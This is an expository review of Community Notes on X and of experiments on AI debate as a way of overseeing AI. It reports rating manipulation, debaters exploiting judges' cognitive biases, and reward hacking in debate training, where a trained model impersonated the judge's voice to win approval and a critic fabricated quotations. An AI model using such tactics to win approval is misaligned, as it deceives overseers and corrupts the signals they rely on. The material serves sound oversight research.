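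The threshold of 0.40 comes from *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm. Notes at or below −0.08 counted as Not Helpful, and those in between were labeled "Needs More Ratings". *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still gives 0.40 as the core threshold. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X now also runs separate models for certain topics and groups of raters, and requires a note's own position to be less than 0.5 from the middle. All these models still use a single axis.

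### How a few raters can block a note

The rule makes it hard for a large camp to push a note through, but it also lets a small camp block one easily. If three of the ten people in the smaller camp change their rating of the broad note from Helpful to Not Helpful, its helpfulness falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and the note disappears, although 77 of the 100 raters still rate it Helpful. Real attacks are harder because X excludes raters who systematically diverge from the group's verdicts.

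Some people have tried to remove notes by organizing raters. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as not helpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but other raters might have turned against the note on their own. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also suggest that small coordinated groups can change which notes appear.

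A less visible problem is that raters may learn to predict the result. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the minority camp then moved toward the majority, and their average distance from the middle fell from 0.52 to 0.41. The shift was larger among existing raters than among newcomers, which supports the idea that the new incentive caused it. But the program was also changing in other ways, and the study had no comparison group unaffected by the incentive.

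Bertani and colleagues also found that raters' positions became less polarized in the seven months after X dropped the 84 percent rule. They think people may have begun to judge notes across political lines. But a rater who has become fairer and one who has learned to guess the outcome may give identical ratings, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right. Agreement is good evidence that a note is true only when it comes from raters who have become fairer.

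### Whether published notes are accurate

The best-known expert check covered a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97 percent entirely accurate, 2 percent partly accurate and 0.5 percent inaccurate, as ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports.

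This is a strong result, but it concerns a subject with plenty of authoritative research. It also doesn't compare published notes with rejected ones, so it can't show how much the rule contributed. The notes' sources may explain part of the result. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers, news media and Wikipedia.

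*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less favorable results. Its automated checks disagreed with human raters on some of the health notes the raters had called Helpful: 11.7 percent when testing for relevance and 14.0 percent when testing for correctness. Some of these notes cited evidence that had little to do with their claims. The automated checks also make mistakes, so these figures aren't error rates, but they suggest that raters don't always open the links.

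There is little direct evidence that the new rule selects better notes than the old one. Bertani and colleagues asked ten evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Notes that appear late or never

Most notes never appear. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88 percent of all notes remain at "Needs More Ratings". Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85 percent of the 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings in its data for June 2026. The share published depended heavily on the topic.

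| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Some notes fail because too few people rate them. A note needs about ten ratings in practice to become Helpful, and 54 percent of undecided notes have fewer. The other 46 percent have enough ratings but no consensus. These figures come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the program.

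Besides politics, raters divide along a second axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding this axis to the model improved its predictions of ratings. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Adding the axis would not by itself get the most divisive notes published, because their helpfulness term is low in both versions of the model. X would also have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough to publish a note when people who trust institutions and people who don't still disagree.

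A low publication rate would matter less if the rule mostly blocked bad notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined about 19,000 posts on which Grok, the chatbot built into X, had given a verdict. X displayed a critical note on about 7 percent of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6 percent of those it rated true. Some of the notes on "true" posts corrected only a detail or the framing. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, critical notes appear more often on false posts than on true ones, but more than nine in ten false posts have no visible correction.

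The notes that do appear can reduce the spread of a post. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared and another that estimated a 62 percent reduction in spread. Late notes have much less effect. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a reduction in reposts of about 50 percent for notes that appear within 12 hours and less than 10 percent for those that take about 48 hours.

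According to Bertani and colleagues, the average displayed note appears 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every six hours, about 95 percent have happened by hour 26. A note that cut the remaining reposts in half would prevent only 2 or 3 percent of the total. Notes that appear sooner than average can prevent a much larger share.

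### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, while only people would rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. To qualify, an AI writer must pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. The checks test whether the links work, whether the language is abusive, and whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, the number of notes the AI writer may submit each day depends on how favorably raters judge its notes.

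AI writers soon became the main source of published notes. In June 2026, a system called the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated Helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. X itself runs the system's six accounts, which wrote 55 percent of Helpful notes in September, according to DiResta's *Briefing*. X had created Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide which posts to correct. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only among the notes submitted.

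Findings differ on whether AI notes do better than human ones. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0 percent of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. But the AI and human writers may have written about different posts, and some posts are much easier to correct than others.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published only 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones. But the AI could see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness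 score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. On the scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

These studies measure what raters approve of, and none had experts check whether the AI notes were more accurate. This matters because X trains the Community Writer on past ratings. The system also uses models to predict which drafts raters will like, holds back the rest, and deletes notes whose first ratings are poor. If raters reward notes with impressive but irrelevant links, a system like this could learn to supply them. That would be judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

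AI writers also do not increase the number of raters. X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that the number of active contributors had stayed roughly flat for two years.

### How the rule differs from a Wikipedia closer

A Wikipedia closer can rule for a minority that has the better arguments, but in Community Notes nobody weighs the reasons behind the ratings. Raters can reject a note because it cites a weak source or because it embarrasses their candidate, and the formula treats both ratings the same way.

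Nobody can slip a personal opinion into the formula's result, and anyone can check it using X's public code and data. A closer has more discretion and relies on ratings of sources that may reflect which editors have stayed on Wikipedia. But attrition can also affect Community Notes, because the algorithm learns its axis from whoever is rating. If most conservatives left, the largest remaining disagreement might be between moderate and radical liberals, and the algorithm would then reward notes that both groups liked. A panel of judges in an AI debate would have the same weakness if all its members came from one side.

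Each rule keeps out some true claims that the other would let in. Community Notes tends to suppress a well-supported correction when one camp is committed to the error. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press website proved that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this, and fact-checkers quickly covered it. People and AI systems both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. On Wikipedia, a closer could cite the same reports and disregard objections without a source.

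Wikipedia excludes true claims that no reliable source has published. Suppose a viral photo is said to show a flood from this morning, but someone finds the same photo in a three-year-old post. A note can link to the old post, and raters from both political sides can see for themselves that the photos match. A Wikipedia editor who drew the same conclusion by comparing the photos would be doing original research, and would have to wait for a newspaper to report it.

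## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

The people who rate Community Notes can agree on a wrong note, and nothing in the process will reveal the error. Experiments on AI debate avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments found no benefit from debate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions, first with one turn for each side and then with two. Neither version made the readers' answers more accurate.

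Later experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with language models arguing about science-fiction stories, and human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy.

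Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in debates to the debater with the right answer, who had usually picked poor quotes from the story. An honest side that argues badly is a problem in court too. Michael and colleagues point out that American prosecutors tend to have more resources than the defense, and that lawyers can hold back evidence to surprise an unprepared opponent.

Hiding a text from the judge is a doubtful way to simulate debaters who are more capable than the judge. If the question is why a character left her spaceship, a single quote may settle it, and the judge understands the quote as well as the debaters do. But a person overseeing a more capable AI may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Debate could work well in the first situation, just by giving the judge missing information, and fail in the second. Carro and colleagues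 cite work with model judges in which debate offered little advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no hidden text.

### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked whether debate still helps when judges have made up their minds about a subject. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds in which either two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers or a single copy argued for one answer, and then answered again.

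Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4 percent before, 60.0 percent after). Mainstream judges and skeptics each gained about 7 points from debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and skeptics 5 points more accurate. In the final version, Rahman and colleagues also test judges on claims about climate change and report that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

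This is a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than it sounds. Before the debates, the skeptics were only about 2 points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had caused few extra errors on these claims. For example, someone who doubts that masks stop COVID-19 can still be right about which of two masks is worse.

Consultancy is also fairly easy to beat, because the adviser argued for a false answer in about half of the sessions. Based on figures from Rahman and colleagues, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the true answer and 37 percent when the adviser argued for a false one. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser who was usually right, consultancy would match debate once the adviser was right about 70 percent of the time.

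In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe a preliminary experiment that was closer to this situation. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban with help from the model GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75 percent right. People who chatted with it got 69 percent, and those who also read a one-turn debate got 73 percent, so neither group did better than if they had accepted all the model's answers.

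That strategy is useless for oversight, though, because it fails completely if the model is deceptive. An adviser who is wrong half the time is unlike today's chatbots, but it tests whether people can resist a bad argument. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, about half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after hearing a single adviser argue for the wrong one.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues used a score on which lower is better and always reporting 50 percent confidence earns 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than if they had always reported 50 percent, and 0.335 after consultancy. Checking an AI's answer can itself create false confidence. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which did not involve debate, 106 people researched a model's answers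 online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

### Judges facing unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Their five experiments with human judges involved 507 people, each of whom took part only once. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three turns each of at most 100 words.

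The researchers first recorded each person's general beliefs about the subject, such as whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. The person then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. After reading a debate over which statement was true, the person chose again.

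Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people in this condition. Random guessing between the two options would average 50 percent, and 92 people guessing would score at least 57.6 percent about one time in eleven. But random guessing can't explain how people changed their answers. Of the 54 people who first chose the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who first chose the right statement switched to the wrong one.

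Among people with a single adviser, 16 corrected a mistake and 18 gave up a correct answer, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than in the debate group. Chance could explain the gap between the two groups' final scores, so the stronger evidence for debate is how much more its judges improved.

Most of the improvement came from people who held the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so more than half were still wrong after hearing the case against their view. Accuracy among people who held the true general belief rose from 62 to 70 percent.

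The rules of the experiment may have made lying harder than it would be in practice. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement. In the debate about aviation policy, the dishonest side therefore had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, and its opponent could rebut this by citing Concorde. A debater free to choose its lie could have accepted that Concorde flew and misrepresented only the policy.

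To see whether people learned anything beyond the question under debate, the researchers had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same subject. For example, after the debate on 1970s policy, they might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They got 58.4 percent right, compared with 50.6 percent on the original question before reading the debate.

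Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since this score is nearly the same as the 57.6 percent on debated questions. But this score was not significantly better than chance. The confidence interval for the difference between the two scores runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the data fit complete transfer and no transfer about equally well.

### When a debater uses rhetorical tricks

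None of these experiments told a debater to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did so with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, before a judge who had not read the story. The researchers prepared 68 debates. Four were plain, and in each of the others, one side used one of four techniques:

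- anchoring the judge on information introduced early
- arguing at greater length
- committing logical fallacies
- using professional-sounding jargon

Each of the 369 participants judged a single debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. A debater who would win half of the plain debates would win nearly 59 percent by using one of the techniques. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. No single technique's effect was statistically significant, but relatively few people saw each one, so this doesn't show that any of them failed.

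Several features of the design could have inflated the effect. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to include a technique, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, as an opponent in a debate is supposed to do. The researchers also kept only debates in which the technique had moved at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a sensible judge might count in their favor.

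However, these were standard tricks that the researchers wrote into the instructions. A model trained to win might find subtler ones or tailor them to a particular judge.

Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, and only two stories used each order, so the difference might come from some mysteries being harder than others rather than from an advantage to speaking first. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each of their debates in both orders.

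Only 30 percent of people correctly identified which side had used a technique. They were less likely than the others to vote for that side (48 versus 63 percent). Recognizing the technique may have protected them. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence rather than, say, motive or opportunity were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Liu and colleagues propose testing checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. The people who focused on physical evidence may simply have been more careful readers, in which case a checklist would help less than this gap suggests.

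These findings are compatible with the gains that Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues found, because a judge can learn from hearing both sides and still lean toward the side with the impressive vocabulary. Those two experiments compared judges' answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared one kind of debate with another and had no judges answer without a debate.

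If the honest debater wins 58 percent of plain debates, a shift of 8.6 points would lower that to 49 percent when only the dishonest side uses tricks and raise it to 66 percent when only the honest side does. The figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that one-sided manipulation could cancel much of the benefit of debate.

The experiments with human judges do not show what happens when both sides use such techniques. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were optimized for persuasiveness, so greater skill on both sides may help judges reach the right answer, at least where one side can prove its point by quoting a text hidden from the judge. But if debaters are trained on human verdicts, the training will reward jargon and length whether or not the debater is right.

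### Whether a jury is harder to fool

A possible defense is to use several judges. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, hopes that methods including the wisdom of crowds and collective deliberation will compensate for fallible human judges. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue more specifically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a diverse jury may reduce the risk of judge hacking. The important measure is how judges do on the worst claims a debater can steer them to, and their average accuracy may conceal this.

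Suppose a judge is wrong about 5 percent of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to any of 20 claims. If the errors fall at random, there is a 64 percent chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 20. If three judges decide by majority vote, that chance falls to about 14 percent when their errors are unrelated, but stays at 64 percent when they all make the same errors. The argument for juries therefore depends on the members making different errors.

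Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel with human judges.

| Procedure | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

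Weighted voting reached the highest accuracy, and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. The voters never met, because the researchers assembled the 72 groups afterward from people who had read the same debate on their own. These people improved by about 13 points individually, so the debate itself accounts for most of the groups' 19-point gain.

Weighting by confidence makes sense because people who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Three quarters of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right. But weighting only raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, which is too small a difference to show that it beats a simple majority.

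A majority vote also amplifies whatever tendency the judges share, so it protects against a trick only when most of them resist it. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 65 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority's rate falls to 35 percent. The manipulation that Liu and colleagues measured, which raises a debater's chance with each judge from 50 to 58.6 percent, would raise it to about 63 percent with a jury of three and 68 percent with a jury of seven.

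Panels of two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes, but their accuracy was practically the same afterward. About as many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one as from a wrong answer to a right one. People who discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, did not become significantly more accurate either.

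Carro and colleagues found that correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, but in panels of language models, not people. The judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that the researchers had instructed to hold a true or false general belief. In panels of three, a judge holding the correct minority view gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge holding a wrong minority view switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. This happened even though the correct judges had reported more confidence.

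The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while seven copies of the same model gained nothing from it. This supports the jury argument's point about diversity, although the experiment can't show whether the different models or the personas were responsible. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

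Mixing models doesn't guarantee different errors, however. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries of models that compare answers without a debate. Among copies of one model family, the correlation between jurors' errors was at least 0.94, where 1 would mean they always failed together. Juries drawn from several families also did worse than they would have with unrelated errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes.

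People may differ from each other more than models do, but the experiments with human panels did not compare varied panels with uniform ones. Debaters in these experiments also defended statements the researchers had assigned. A direct test of the jury argument would let debaters search for claims that a panel gets wrong, and measure whether they find fewer when the panel is more varied.

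## Experiments that train models by debate or replace debate with mediation

In the experiments with human judges, the verdicts did not change the AI debaters. But debate is mainly intended for training, where the verdicts do change them. A model that has argued before the same judge many thousands of times can learn which misleading arguments that judge accepts.

Earlier work that trained models to debate had not made judges significantly more accurate, according to the 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. That study reported the first improvement, on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Newer experiments let a model give its own answer and test whether training makes that answer correct more often.

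### How training teaches a model to fool its judge

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, but no program can reliably grade a research plan, so developers may use another AI model as the judge. Training then rewards the model both for real improvement and for exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

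*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of debate training on reward hacking at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. The researchers used the problems' known answers only to monitor the training.

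In the version without debate, the model, called Alice, writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. She had learned to write comments in the judge's own voice, as if it had already approved her solution. By 30 percent of the way through training, she was doing this or something similar about 90 percent of the time. The judge also became less thorough, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

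### What a critic adds

In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who reads Alice's solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Only Alice's first answer matters after training. For that reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post with the same title as the paper that they don't mind if Bob lies, as long as his attacks push Alice toward correct solutions.

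Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. When the researchers scored her with the true answers instead of a judge, it peaked at 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued with debate, which matters more than the small gain of two points because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and it's time to stop training.

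Kenton and colleagues also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. This correlation is more informative than the share of correct verdicts. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75 percent of the time, but its verdicts don't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

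Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player version stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even without a critic, and a one-player version trained at the same pace would help rule this out. The comparison of peaks also rests on few training runs: four with debate, three without it, and one with the true answers.

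### Why the critic needs a word limit

These results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words on Bob's criticism. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his criticism grew much longer. The judge favored long arguments, so he won almost every debate, and accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players.

Even with the word limit, Bob quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to demand that the judge reject Alice's answer, though he also pointed out real gaps in her reasoning. In most runs, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, since he earned points only when Alice lost them. A word limit can also prevent a critic from fully explaining subtle errors, some of which take more than 150 words to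 explain.

A rebuttal from Alice can help when the judge is especially weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then won by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and her accuracy was nearly as high as under the normal judge. A rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

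Another experiment raises doubts about whether truth has an advantage in debate. When the researchers rewarded Bob for correctly classifying fixed solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it fairly well. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind contrast their findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained models in a similar way. Solutions also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and did so more as training went on. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model, limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (fewer than 600 words), and gave it easier problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models, harder problems and short critiques. It's unclear which difference mattered most,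 but the word limit on critiques is a plausible candidate, since DeepMind's own critic came to dominate without it.

It is also uncertain whether the critic has to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and picking those that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions this way sometimes made them less accurate, and adding a critic reduced or removed the problem on programming tasks and formal proofs. But selecting the best critiques brought no significant further gain. Kenton and colleagues, in contrast, found that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that training can teach a model a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, while picking among ready-made answers cannot. A fixed critic might therefore cope with selection but not with training. Arcadia's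 main experiments also covered only 28 questions.

### When a critic helps a weaker model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies judges without training any models. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution alone. Nobody assigns the proposer a false answer, so this baseline is harder to beat than the consultancy in most experiments with human judges.

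Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added three pairings on mathematics and reported how much debate changed the judge's accuracy. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
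| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

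Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This helps in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat its mistakes.

Not every gain in the table shows that the critic was useful. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did about as well when it saw only the solution (0.750) as it did after a full debate (0.746), on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Debate beat consultancy there because hearing the proposer defend itself made the judge worse.

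Elasky and colleagues concluded from the first five pairings that a critic helps if it spots wrong solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims. The judges that benefited nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts on code when it heard only the proposer. When there was a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 percent and mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead.

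Even the better judges may rely on the critic too much. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labeled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without checking it. This works only if the critic is honest. A reader of their post objected that the procedure was closer to grading with an assistant than to adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

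The critic had no incentive to lie, which may also explain why rebuttals added nothing here. In the pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In DeepMind's experiment with the weakened judge, the critic had learned to bluff, and a reply helped much more.

Carro and colleagues tested model judges on the same debates about science and technology that had helped people. In these debates, one debater always defended a false statement. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o did not change significantly. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

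The larger models already knew most of the answers, so these debates could not help them much. The researchers therefore instructed judges to hold a true or a false belief about each subject. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 instead held more strongly to the belief it started with. Its accuracy rose slightly when that belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. A developer can't assume that a model will judge debates well just because it does well on other tests or because people benefit from the same debates.

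### Letting the advisers change sides

If weak judges handle arguments badly, one alternative is to give them fewer arguments to settle. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow from human mediation, in which a mediator helps the parties reach agreement instead of choosing a winner. Two AI advisers first answer a question separately. If their answers differ, the procedure continues:

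1. Each adviser reads the other's latest argument and looks for the crux, the premise, step or subquestion on which they really differ.
2. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are, and either keeps its own or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

If Ruth and Karl followed this procedure, they might find that their quarrel about the UN depends on whether any historian has linked the number of wars to the UN's record. They could then look for a historian who has.

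The exchange can end in three ways. In a truth consensus, both advisers settle on the right answer. In an agreement trap, both settle on the wrong one. In a disagreement collapse, they still disagree when time runs out and the judge has to choose. A standard debate always ends in disagreement collapse because neither side is allowed to concede.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 graduate-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was initially right. Judges averaged 62.1 percent accuracy with this procedure and 49.2 percent with debate, which is about the same as random guessing between the two answers. The procedure did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the advantage was statistically significant in eight.

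Other comparisons are less favorable to the new procedure. Always trusting the stronger adviser would have given 64.6 percent. Judges who read arguments that the advisers had written independently averaged 57.0 percent, and for the pairing of GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 this beat the new procedure (59.3 versus 56.5 percent). But in a version where each adviser was initially right about half the time, the procedure still averaged about 59 percent, compared with 42 percent for debate, so the advisers did not simply defer to the stronger one.

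### When agreement on a wrong answer cancels the gain

Each pair of advisers reached agreement on at least 96 percent of its questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the advisers.

Jiang and colleagues express this in a formula. Leaving out the rare cases in which the judge rejects both advisers' answers, it is

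accuracy ≈ T + qD

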